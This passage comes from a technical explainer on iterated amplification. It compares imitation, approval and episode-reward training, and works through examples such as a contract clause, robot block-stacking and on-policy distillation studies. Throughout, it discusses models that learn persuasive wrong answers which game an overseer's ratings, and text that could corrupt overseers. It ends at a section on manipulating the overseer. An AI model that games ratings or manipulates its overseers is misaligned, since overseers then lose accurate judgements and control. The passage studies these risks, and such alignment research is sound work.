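| 0.05 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
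| 0.02 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

No value of β gives mostly B. B is the most likely answer only when β is between about 0.09 and 0.14, and even then C is at least two-thirds as likely as B. The penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, not on whether an answer is right. The team has to rate C lower to get B without C.

### What approval training converges to

With perfect imitation, the next model gives the answer that the team would give. With perfect approval training, it gives the answer that the team would rate highest:

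Imitation: Xₙ₊₁(q) = the answer of Amplify(H, Xₙ) to q

Approval: Xₙ₊₁(q) = the answer y to which Amplify(H, Xₙ) gives the highest rating

Continuing the imitation rule leads to HCH, in which H's helpers are humans who consult further humans. Continuing the approval rule leads to a different tree, which Hubinger derives. In that tree, H's helper is a model that maximises the approval of another human, whose own helper is an older model that maximises the approval of yet another human, and so on down. Because the helpers differ, the approval rule does not lead to the answer HCH would rate highest.

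HCH's answers are hard to predict, but the approval tree's are harder. HCH's answers are what people would write with help from other people. In the approval tree, humans ask questions and give ratings, and models write all the answers. Each answer is the highest-rated of all possible texts, including many that no person would think of, so knowing how people usually write doesn't help much in predicting it. Each model also has a different judge, because each human is helped by a model from a different round.

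In the contract example, C earned 0.9 because H didn't check clause 9. Suppose H now asks a copy of the model whether clause 9 covers these goods, and the copy correctly replies that it covers only spare parts. H might then cut C's rating to 0.3. The average rating would fall to 0.69, the three multipliers would become +0.01, +0.11 and −0.39, and training would end with B, which is better than anything imitation would have produced. But the copy was also trained to win approval. If the previous round's team gave its highest rating to a confident reply that clause 9 covers everything, the copy would give H that reply, and C would keep its 0.9.

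Approval training can beat imitation when correct replies earn higher ratings than persuasive errors throughout the tree. Even well-intentioned humans may rate the persuasive errors higher. Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee that this tree is outer aligned, especially since the models may find ways to game the ratings.

Developers could avoid the nested maximisers by training a model to approximate HCH through imitation and then using it as a fixed judge for one further model. The further model would still search for the text the judge rates highest, but all of the judge's helpers would resemble humans.

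Hubinger mentions another solution, which makes HCH the limit again. H decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then rates how close the model's answer is to it. In the example, A would now get the top rating and training would converge to A, as it does with imitation. Imitation is therefore a special case of the approval objective, in which H approves only of what H would have done. The solution is imperfect because H still has to read the model's answer to rate it, and reading it could change how H thinks about the question.

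### Rewarding a whole task

Some tasks can't be completed in a single answer. The customer might want the model to find the price clause, write to the supplier and deal with the reply. Under the episode-reward objective, the amplified overseer gives a reward rₜ at each step t, and training maximises the expected return over the whole task.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) developed the best-known scheme of this kind. A person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then works out how to get high scores from the reward model through reinforcement learning, so the person only has to teach it what to achieve and doesn't have to comment on every interaction.

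The scheme relies on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a hard question may be no easier than answering it, although judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes recursive reward modelling for tasks that a person can't judge alone. A first agent learns from a person's unaided feedback. It then helps the person evaluate a second agent, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on. One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Assessing a whole novel for every round of feedback would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each assistant has an easier job than the novelist and was also trained by reward modelling. The person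 has to divide up the evaluation without leaving gaps. If no assistant looks at the dialogue, for instance, the novelist could write it in arbitrary, unwanted ways and still earn full reward.

Leike and colleagues describe this as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. In terms of the loop, the earlier agent is X, the person helped by that agent is Amplify(H, X), and the agent in training is the next model. One difference is that the earlier agent helps evaluate the task and doesn't have to do it. Leike and colleagues also allow a single model to play every role, and Hubinger shows that in that version the two diagrams describe the same procedure.

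The recursion is a separate matter from the long task. A team could use recursive reward modelling to judge single answers, and the result would be a form of approval-based amplification. One person could also reward a long task without any helpers. The approval objective can use a reward model too. What sets the episode-reward objective apart is how training assigns credit. Leaving out the baselines, the two updates for the action aₜ in situation sₜ are

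Approval: rₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Episode reward: (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the model has found the price clause and is choosing between two emails to the supplier. One firmly demands that the supplier withdraw its latest increase, and the other modestly asks how the supplier calculated inflation. H prefers the firm email, but the supplier would refuse the demand. The supplier would answer the modest email with a calculation that contains an obvious mistake, and the next step would go well.

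| | Reward for the email | Reward for the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm email | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Modest email | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If the model currently sends each email half the time, the approval objective compares each email's immediate reward with the average, 0.7, so the firm email gets a multiplier of +0.1 and the modest one −0.1. The episode-reward objective compares each email's total reward with the average total, 1.3, so the firm email gets −0.2 and the modest one +0.2. H's judgments are the same in both cases, but the two objectives train the model in opposite directions.

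Approval training can take later consequences into account. If H had foreseen the supplier's reply, H could have given the modest email 0.9 straight away. But later consequences affect an action's rating only through the team's predictions at the time. With the episode-reward objective, the model can discover by trial which actions lead to high rewards, even if nobody on the team can explain why. That objective also gives credit to an action that raises later rewards in a way H would object to.

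Leike and colleagues think the approval arrangement demands a lot of the user, who has to know roughly how to do the task well to rate the long-term value of each action. They note that training on such feedback typically doesn't produce strongly superhuman performance. Amplification is an attempt to meet that demand with a team that can predict consequences better than one person can.

Nobody has a good description of what the episode-reward objective converges to. For recursive reward modelling, Hubinger redraws the approval tree with reward modelling in place of approval at every level, but adds that the limit of even a single round of reward modelling is unknown. Leike and colleagues offer a proof that a suitable reward function exists if acceptable behaviour is possible at all. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if everything it has done so far is acceptable.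 The hard part is getting a team to supply that reward. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether one agent's small mistakes as an evaluator cause larger ones in the next agent. If the errors stay bounded and reward modelling produces an aligned agent at each level, an argument by induction would show that the whole sequence is aligned.

| | Imitation | Approval | Episode reward |
|---|---|---|---|
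| Training signal | The team's own answer | The team's rating of one answer, or its choice between two | The team's rewards over a whole task |
| What gets credit | Matching the team's answer | The answer that earned the rating, and no earlier one | Each action, for its own reward and all later ones |
| Known optimum | HCH | A tree of humans with approval-maximising models as helpers; hard to describe further | For recursive reward modelling, a similar tree with reward-trained models; the limit of even one round is unknown |
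| What the team must supply | Answers good enough to copy | Ratings that already allow for later consequences | Reliable judgments of results as they appear |

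## Whether the objectives differ once the overseer can search

William_S argues that imitation and approval training can aim for the same answer. Imitation aims for the answer the team would write, and approval training aims for the answer the team would rate highest. These are the same if the team writes its answers by searching for the one it rates highest.

### The equivalence argument

The argument starts with a question and the set of all allowed answers. That set is small for a move in an Atari game, large for a reply of under a hundred characters, and infinite for a reply of any length. Let y\* be the answer that the amplified overseer rates highest. William_S compares two ways of updating the model, and calls the first one imitation:

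1. Take the current model's answer as the best so far.
2. Sample another answer from the allowed set and ask the amplified overseer how good it is.
3. If it gets a higher rating than the best so far, keep it instead.
4. After a chosen number of samples, adjust the model to make the surviving answer more probable.

The second way is REINFORCE, which samples its answers from the model itself.

If each sample has probability p of being y\*, the first method misses y\* in all N samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows, however small p is. REINFORCE also keeps moving probability towards the highest-rated answer. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods therefore produce a model that answers y\*. William_S concludes that training for approval doesn't change which tasks amplification can perform.

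Unlimited computation is a large assumption, since a string of 100 letters and spaces can take more than 10¹⁴³ forms.

Two commenters objected that the first method isn't imitation. Wei Dai pointed out that the team might search only a little, perhaps for safety, and so not find y\*. An imitator should then reproduce the answer the team did give. Rohin Shah said that the first method is random search followed by a gradient step, and would be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm if it used any other reward in place of the overseer's rating. To imitate the team, developers would ask it the question and train on its reply. Hubinger also classes both methods as approval-based.

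William_S replied that the person being imitated may do anything to reach an answer, including searching all possible outputs for the one with the highest rating. Shah is right about the method as written, in which the training program does the searching, but William_S is right about the objective. Imitation trains the next model to give the same answer as Amplify(H, X), however H finds it. If H always returns the highest-rated answer, imitation and approval have the same target.

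H could run a search of this size with only a few subquestions, as the wildcard task in the 2018 experiments shows. In that task, H fills a gap in the pattern with 0 and then with 1, and adds the two answers. If H kept the better answer instead, the tree would search every string that fits the pattern. With forty gaps, that is over a trillion strings, but at each step H only asks two subquestions and compares the replies. A real model probably couldn't learn to do such a search in one call, but the ideal tree of humans has no such limit.

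### How searching changes the contract answer

In the contract example, the model gives the team's usual answer (A) 60% of the time, the better answer (B) 30% of the time, and the persuasive but wrong answer (C) 10% of the time. H rates C highest and A lowest.

Suppose H asks copies of the model for N candidates and passes on the one with the highest rating, instead of writing an answer from scratch. Suppose also that the next model imitates H perfectly. H passes on A only if every candidate is A, which has probability 0.6ᴺ. H passes on C if at least one candidate is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ. Otherwise, H passes on B.

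| Candidates compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| 50 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

B peaks at four candidates and then gives way to C, much as under approval training. The model imitates perfectly in every row, and C wins because H overrates it.

Even small searches add up over several rounds. If H compares two candidates per round, taking them from the newest model each time, the result after five rounds is the same as comparing 32 candidates from the original model. By then 97% of the answers are C. This assumes that H's ratings stay the same, but a stronger team might check clause 9 and rate C lower. If the team doesn't improve in that way, limiting the search in each round does not limit the total across rounds.

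### Rating how close an answer is

Approval can turn into imitation if H writes an answer first and then rates how close the model's answer is to it, but this works less well when the team's answers vary. Suppose the team gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and H rates a match 1 and a mismatch 0. A model that copied these frequencies would average 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always gave the more common answer would average 0.6, so training on these ratings would remove the less common answer, while log-likelihood training would keep both.

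Reading the model's answer could also sway H, as Hubinger warned. If H has written A and then reads B, H must mark B down to rate closeness honestly, despite knowing that B is better. If H gives B credit for being right, the rating again partly measures approval, and a false argument could lead H to give C the same credit. Hubinger contrasts this with a counterfactual oracle, a proposed AI system whose answers are scored only when nobody reads them.

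A program could compare the two texts instead, but a simple one would treat "once a year" and "annually" as different. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano has a second AI system, the evaluator, make the comparison. The model's action usually goes ahead, but occasionally the system pauses first and H chooses an action without seeing the model's. The evaluator then sees both actions and guesses which is which. A correct guess scores 1 for the evaluator and −1 for the model, and a wrong guess reverses the scores.

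H never reads the model's answer in this design, so the answer can't influence H. The design also solves the problem with varied answers, because a model that always gave the more common answer would be easy to spot whenever H gave the other. The result still depends on what the evaluator can detect.

Whether the objectives differ also depends on how H behaves. Christiano's *imitation and justification* describes a game in which two systems argue about a proposed move. A person sometimes takes the place of one of them, and an evaluator reads the whole argument and guesses which players are human. If the people always win, the evaluator can learn to treat winning as a sign of being human, so the models have to learn to win too. The models still learn to pursue whatever the people were pursuing, even though nobody scores the argument.

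Christiano thinks this game keeps most of the advantages of approval, with little risk that a model will satisfy a request in a perverse way. That seems reasonable if the people argue as people normally do. It would be much less reassuring if they tested thousands of arguments on a simulated judge and used the one that worked best.

### What a ban on searching would cost

The equivalence depends on H searching, so developers could break it by telling H not to search. In a later discussion, William_S agreed that imitation could become a distinct method if H were forbidden to search arbitrary text for whatever earns the most approval. But William_S thought it could take a lot more alignment work to write such rules without making the system much less capable.

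A ban on all searching would be too broad, because it would cover a lawyer who picks the better of two readings of a clause, or a person who asks for three drafts of an email. A workable rule would have to limit how many candidates H may compare and where they may come from. The source matters because small searches can compound from round to round. Taking candidates only from a fixed model trained on unaided people would prevent this, but H would also lose the better candidates that later models could suggest.

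Some problems may be solvable only by search. William_S gives the example of finding better ways to split up problems than people use now. Imitation can copy the methods people demonstrate, but finding a better one seems to require trying many and keeping those that rate well. A tree of humans could similarly make up for a lack of sudden insight by generating many ideas and checking each one.

Another safety measure, limiting overseers to very short pieces of text, could make searching more necessary. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), an earlier post by William_S, discusses this limit, which is meant to protect the team from text that could corrupt a member, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. A corrupted member could pass the text on to the others. Christiano guessed that it would probably be safe if each overseer could receive only about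 10⁸ different inputs, which corresponds to roughly ten words of typical English. He thought 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe.

People who see only ten words at a time lose abilities that depend on seeing the whole task. For example, they translate sentences less well because they can't use knowledge they can't put into words. The post suggests that the team might recover some of this ability by searching through possible solutions. So a rule that protects H from dangerous text could make H more dependent on the kind of search that a second rule forbids.

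Developers can also restrict approval training. William_S suggests automatic checks that discard any answer outside a class known to be safe. In a debate between two models, for instance, each move might have to be a direct quotation from a human-written text. In the contract example, this rule would exclude C's false explanation, although a model could still mislead H by quoting clause 9 without saying that it covers only spare parts. A tightly restricted approval scheme could therefore involve less search than an imitation scheme in which H may do anything.

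### Using approval only where it is needed

William_S prefers to use imitation for any problem that people can split into parts and solve without searching, because imitation seems more likely to be safe by default for such problems. Approval would be used only for the remaining problems, but the worry is that there may be many of them.

One task can contain both kinds. William_S gives a chain of questions about an Atari game, and the same chain works for an email to the supplier:

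- "What should the email say?" The model learns to write the email that the team rates highest.
- "How good is this email?" The model learns to imitate the team's assessment.
- "What is the most useful fact about how the supplier will react?" The team asks this while assessing the email, and the model learns to give the fact that the team rates most useful.

The second question doesn't involve search directly, but the team's assessment relies on an answer to the third question, which does. If the search selects a persuasive falsehood, the model will learn to imitate an assessment based on it. Using imitation for some of the questions therefore reduces the amount of searching, but the results of the remaining searches can still affect the imitated answers.

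William_S also suggests combining both updates on a single question, as an existing method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations does. In the contract example, where the team demonstrates A, this could mean maximising

w × log π(A) + (1 − w) × E[R]

where w is the weight on imitation and E[R] is the average rating. With w = 0.05 the best possible model gives A 26% of the time and C 74%. With w at one-sixth or more, it always gives A. No weight produces any B, because the demonstrations support only A and the ratings favour C. If H corrected C's rating to 0.3, the same w of 0.05 would give 53% A and 47% B. Demonstrations can hold the model near A, but they can't tell it which departures from A are improvements.

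### Differences that remain

With limited computation, the model's starting point affects which objective learns faster. Suppose the model gives the team's answer once in a million attempts. REINFORCE would need a million samples, on average, to produce that answer once, while log-likelihood training raises its probability in the first update. William_S therefore expects imitation to learn faster when good human demonstrations are available. REINFORCE could be faster when the demonstrations are poor, or when the model can't reproduce them exactly.

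The two objectives also differ in who controls the search. An imitated H can decide for each question how many candidates to compare, and can stop if the candidates start to look strange, whereas approval training searches on every question, under settings the developers chose beforehand.

A limited search also keeps the model closer to its starting point, at least for one round. H can select an answer only if it appears among the candidates, so comparing N candidates can make an answer at most N times as likely. If the model gives a harmful answer one time in a million and H compares ten candidates, the next model will give it at most one time in 100,000. Approval training has no such limit. If H rates the harmful answer highest, enough training will make the model give it every time.

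This protection disappears over many rounds. After six rounds of comparing ten candidates from the newest model, H has in effect compared a million from the original. If H's ratings have not changed, the model gives the harmful answer 63% of the time. William_S warns that a long series of approval updates could move a model far from the original human demonstrations and suggests limiting that distance. An imitated team that searches needs the same limit, measured from the original demonstrations rather than from the previous round's model.

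## When the trained model cannot copy the overseer

As the amplified overseer gets stronger, it will eventually give answers that the trained model can't reproduce in one call. Training then produces the closest copy available, which can be a bad one.

Christiano's main objection to imitation, in his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, is that the trained model may be unable to copy the overseer. Machines and people have different abilities, and a machine that beats people at most things may still be unable to match them at others. Christiano agrees that copying has an attractive safety property, since a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't do.

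### The block-stacking example

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Although we would like it to stack the blocks slowly every time, by most natural measures it would imitate the person best by always failing.

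Let s be the probability that the robot stacks slowly, so that it fails with probability 1 − s. The reverse KL divergence is

KL(robot ‖ human) = (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/0.05] + s log[s/0]

If the robot always fails, this equals log 20, or about 3.0. If it ever stacks slowly, the last term is infinite because the person never does.

The forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks fast. Real models give every output some probability, so suppose that the robot has a 0.1% chance of a fast stack:

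KL(human ‖ robot) = 0.95 log[0.95/0.001] + 0.05 log[0.05/(0.999 − s)]

Moving probability from failing to slow stacking raises the second term without changing the first. The table also shows the average rating from an overseer who gives a slow stack 0.8 and a collapse 0.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing what the human does | Reverse KL (robot first) | Forward KL (human first) | Average rating |
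|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 6.36 | 0 |
| Stacks slowly half the time | 2.5% | infinite | 6.40 | 0.4 |
| Stacks slowly 90% of the time | 0.5% | infinite | 6.48 | 0.72 |

Only the rating favours slow stacking. The forward KL favours failure, though only slightly. Training against a discriminator also favours failure. Given equal numbers of attempts by the person and the robot, the discriminator can identify every slow stack as the robot's, but if the robot always fails, it misclassifies the person's collapses as the robot's.

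In this example, developers also wouldn't want the safety guarantee that the robot does only what the person would do, because the right behaviour is something the person never does.

A measure that treats stacking slowly as close to stacking quickly would fix this example, but only because someone has already decided that a standing tower matters more than speed. Nobody has a measure like that for written answers in general, and asking H to judge how close two answers are would mean training on H's ratings again instead of imitation.

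The same thing could happen with the supply contract. Suppose a customer asks how high a price the supplier could charge in year ten. The team usually gives the figure in one line, but 5% of the time it replies that the contract is unclear. The new model can work out the figure only by going year by year, which takes a page, so its closest copy of the team would be to always reply that the contract is unclear.

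A language model can also fail by copying the form of an answer without its content, such as when it gives a wrong figure in one confident line. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) notes that in earlier research, models learned another model's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

### Simpler demonstrations

The person could solve the robot's problem by stacking slowly, and the team could similarly write out the price calculation year by year. Wei Dai compared this to a teacher simplifying a lesson for a child, and suggested doing it by trial and error. The team would make its demonstrations gradually harder, return to easier ones when the model stopped learning well, and then try another way to improve its performance.

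The 2018 amplification experiments also made the problems gradually harder, but the team's way of answering stayed the same.

Christiano also suggested simpler demonstrations, but warned that they might be much harder to produce than ordinary ones because the demonstrator has to know what the model can and can't do. The same problem affects explanations. In *imitation and justification*, where the model learns to give reasons along with its moves, he noted that people might have to adjust their reasons to make them learnable.

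Research on language models supports the basic idea. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to three billion parameters (adjustable weights) did not consistently benefit from training on long worked solutions or on larger models' solutions. Training on a mix of long and short solutions, or of larger and smaller models' solutions, worked better than training on either kind alone. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests that small models struggle because developers train the strongest reasoning models to solve problems, not to produce solutions that a small model can learn from.

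Some researchers adjust the teacher to fall between a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), small models typically learn most from such a teacher.

These researchers can find the best level of difficulty by testing the resulting models on problems with known answers. An amplified team working on a transit plan has no such test, so it would have to judge whether a simpler demonstration was still good enough.

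### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* frames the search for easier demonstrations as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the model in training, and Eva is an evaluator who guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced an action. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh.

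In the block-stacking example, Eva first learns that fast stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. Because Hugh always completes the task, Eva can now identify Arthur by a collapsed pile but not by a slow stack. Arthur therefore learns to stack slowly, although nobody has rated its work.

Christiano describes the result as the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. Suppose Eva divides all the ways of doing a task into those that look like Hugh's and those that look like Arthur's. Training gets stuck if Hugh can't do the task in any of the Arthur-like ways and Arthur can't do it in any of the Hugh-like ways. The intersection can do the task if Eva can't learn any division that causes this. The intersection may be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move at all.

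Christiano proposed the game because real systems are likely to have uneven abilities. Approval suits a weak system that can't fool the overseer, while imitation requires one strong enough to copy the overseer. But a system might learn to manipulate people before it can imitate them, and then neither method suits it.

The game is hard for Hugh, who has to understand what Eva looks for. Eva could explain her guesses, or Hugh could learn by trial and error, and AI assistants could help him act like Arthur. Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly equal in strength, as in other training with a discriminator. Further rounds of amplification would then have to build up from the intersection to everything Arthur can do. Christiano was less sure of this process than of the equivalent one for approval.

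This is even harder for a large team, because each member sees only a small part of the task but the team's whole answer has to look like the model's.

### A reward inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain what the demonstrator did, and then trains the model to maximise that function. If the inferred function rewards a standing tower, the robot can earn the reward by stacking slowly.

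Demonstrations contain little evidence about compromises the demonstrator never has to make. Christiano's example is a person who always builds perfect towers quickly. Watching this person doesn't reveal how much quality to give up for speed, or whether a short stable tower is better than a tall shaky one. Developers could ask the person, but to learn from the replies they would need a model of how people's statements relate to what they want.

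A more serious problem is that a learned function that scores behaviour is itself a rater, so it has the problems of direct rating. In the contract example, the persuasive wrong answer relies on a false reading of clause 9. The team's demonstrations never contain that false reading, so the function can't learn from them to give it a low score. The reward could instead apply to possible states of the world, but then the model would need a particular kind of internal world model, and Christiano doesn't know whether such systems would be competitive.

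Some forms of inverse reinforcement learning are closer to imitation than to rating. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. The method repeatedly searches for a score that separates the expert from every strategy the learner has tried, and the learner then searches for a strategy that scores highly. This score, the method's "reward", serves the same purpose as Eva's guesses.

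The method can also fail in the same way as the block-stacking robot. Suppose an expert at a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The method may use star collecting to identify the expert. The learner then chases stars and gets very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's total by other means. Christiano proposes that the expert stop collecting stars, so that the method has to use another difference.

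Christiano was more optimistic in this essay than in *Against mimicry*. He still thought imitating is often harder than reaching the goal some other way. But he pointed out that researchers already choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can copy, and he did not expect the problem to become radically harder as AI improves.

### Can a teacher be too strong?

In research on distillation, the "teacher" is the model that supplies the example and the "student" is the model that learns from it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from a range of teachers, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, the average negative log-likelihood it gives to ordinary text, and fitted a formula of the form

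student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

A better teacher has a lower loss, but it is also harder for the student to model, so the gap between their losses widens. Eventually the gap grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size.

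A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, but in these experiments the decline was gradual, and no student resembled a robot that always fails. Some students outperformed their teachers.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, question how much the gap matters in practice. They repeated some of Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments and found that distillation usually made the student worse at mathematics, whichever teacher it had. The original comparison also used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

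Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks with more room for improvement and trained students on every problem their teacher had solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of these showed some sign of a capacity gap. When one teacher wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones, only two of 10 tasks did. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

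The stronger teacher helped mostly by supplying more correct solutions. The experimenters could select those solutions because they knew the answers, but developers of an amplified overseer often won't know them.

Iterated amplification has an advantage over these experiments because the gap between teacher and student can be small in any one round. The teacher contains copies of the student's predecessor and may be only slightly better than that predecessor. This helps until the student reaches the limit of what a model of its size can learn. The teacher may keep improving after that, widening the gap.

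### Scoring text that the student wrote

On-policy distillation, now a common way to train language models, makes imitation easier in another way. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so one early error can take it further and further from anything it saw in training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it:

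1. The student writes an answer, y.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, given the text so far.
3. Each token gets the score log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where P is the teacher and π is the student.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student wrote "first" with probability 70% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.64. If the student wrote "third" with probability 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +1.39. The average score at each point is minus the reverse KL, so the reinforcement learning algorithm reduces the reverse KL, which is still an imitation objective.

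Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general version that can mix the student's text with existing text and use other divergences. They distilled a model of about three billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On average, the students improved about twice as much as with earlier distillation methods on summarisation and arithmetic, and 1.7 times as much on translation.

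The scores measure how likely the teacher was to write each token, not how good the token is. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the puzzle, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

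A person can't say how likely they were to write each word, so an amplified overseer would need some adaptation to do this job. A model that imitates H, like the one in the 2018 experiments, could supply those probabilities after the team has consulted its helpers.

### Does on-policy distillation repair the failure?

On-policy distillation doesn't repair the block-stacking failure in general. A student that can produce only some of the possible behaviours minimises the reverse KL by giving each of those behaviours a probability proportional to the teacher's. Suppose the teacher fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly 0.1% of the time. If the student can't stack fast, its best copy of the teacher fails about 98% of the time and stacks slowly about 2% of the time. The student stacks slowly more often than it fails only if the teacher does too.

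Even that may not be enough with the usual form of training, which adjusts each token for its own score and ignores the scores of later tokens. Suppose the teacher works slowly in 20% of its attempts and always succeeds in those. In the other 80% it works fast, and its stack collapses the usual 5% of the time. Fast collapses then make up 4% of all attempts and slow successes 20%, so a student trained on whole attempts would stack slowly 83% of the time. But if training scores the choice of speed separately, the student copies the teacher's split, working fast in 80% of its attempts and dropping the blocks in all of those.

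Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that counting later scores would be more mathematically correct, but found that doing so didn't improve results. This suggests that leaving them out did little harm on the tasks the lab tried, where the student could usually follow the teacher's approach.

Changing the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two and is never infinite. In the original block example, with an equal mixture, it is 0.59 for a robot that always fails and 0.69, the maximum, for one that always stacks slowly, so minimizing it still favors the robot that fails.

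*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel in real language models. The change in a sampled token's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)². For the same score, a probability of 0.1% therefore changes about 150 times less than one of 30%. In a small simulation, training suppressed the student's most likely token, but the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero and the lost probability went to other tokens.

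The same thing happened with a real student and teacher that used different markers to end their answers. Training suppressed the student's marker without teaching the student to use the teacher's, so its answers grew longer and more repetitive. The two models still agreed closely on the next token almost everywhere, because the teacher also tended to repeat itself when given repetitive text. Giving both models the same marker fixed the problem. This student could produce the teacher's marker but almost never did, whereas the robot can't stack fast at all.

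If the student can learn the teacher's behaviour but rarely produces it, developers can remedy this by first training the student on the teacher's own text. Zhang, Liao and colleagues switched to the forward KL wherever the student gave the teacher's likely tokens too little probability, which raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with the reverse KL followed a lookup procedure perfectly but got most of the looked-up numbers wrong, for example giving 0135 instead of 8135. Training with the forward KL taught it the numbers. But the forward KL's mode-covering tendency is still a drawback if the student lacks the capacity to match the teacher.

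A strong teacher can also fail for reasons unrelated to the student's capacity. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a student with 1.5 billion parameters two different teachers. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and with it the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other had seven billion parameters and scored slightly higher, but the student learned nothing from it. When they used the larger teacher to train the smaller one, the smaller one lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning.

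Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning and that the teacher must know something new to the student. This is mildly encouraging for amplification, where the teacher is also an improved version of the student's predecessor.

Researchers disagree about how to recognise a bad teacher in advance. The strongest teacher also failed in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which found that success depended on whether the teacher's scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. But in Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the unsuccessful teacher's scores separated them about as well as the successful teacher's did.

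Long answers cause a further difficulty. On-policy distillation is meant to teach students to recover from mistakes, but the teacher's scores are least reliable after a long series of them, because it has to judge text that it would never have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues let a teacher take over from the student partway through long solutions. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 the advantage was only 2 points. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student's solution was heading for a wrong answer. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also list unreliable guidance on the student's text among the method's main failures.

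To make the robot stack slowly, training needs a signal that a slow success is better than a failure. Agarwal and colleagues show how to add one by combining on-policy distillation with a reward. With the reverse KL, this is the approval objective with its penalty β, except that the teacher replaces the reference model. Suppose a slow stack earns a reward of 0.8 and a collapse earns 0, and the teacher stacks slowly 0.1% of the time. The robot that maximizes this objective stacks slowly only 4% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. If the teacher never stacked slowly, even a tiny penalty would prevent the robot from doing so.

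Christiano also concluded that falling back on maximisation was the sensible response, and the only one people understood at the time. The overseer then has to judge work it would never have produced itself, such as a page of year-by-year calculations where it would have written a single line.

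## How each objective rewards manipulating the overseer

A model manipulates its overseer when it raises its rating by affecting the overseer's judgement rather than by doing the task better. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training on ratings makes highly rated answers more common regardless of why they were rated highly.

It helps to split the rating of an answer into two parts:

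R(q, y) = V(q, y) + e(q, y)

V is the rating H would give after checking everything relevant, and e is the error in the rating H actually gives. In the contract example, H rates the persuasive wrong answer (C) 0.9 but would rate it 0.3 after reading clause 9, so V is 0.3 and e is 0.6. H rates the team's usual answer (A) 0.7 and the better one (B) 0.8, both without error.

### What each objective rewards

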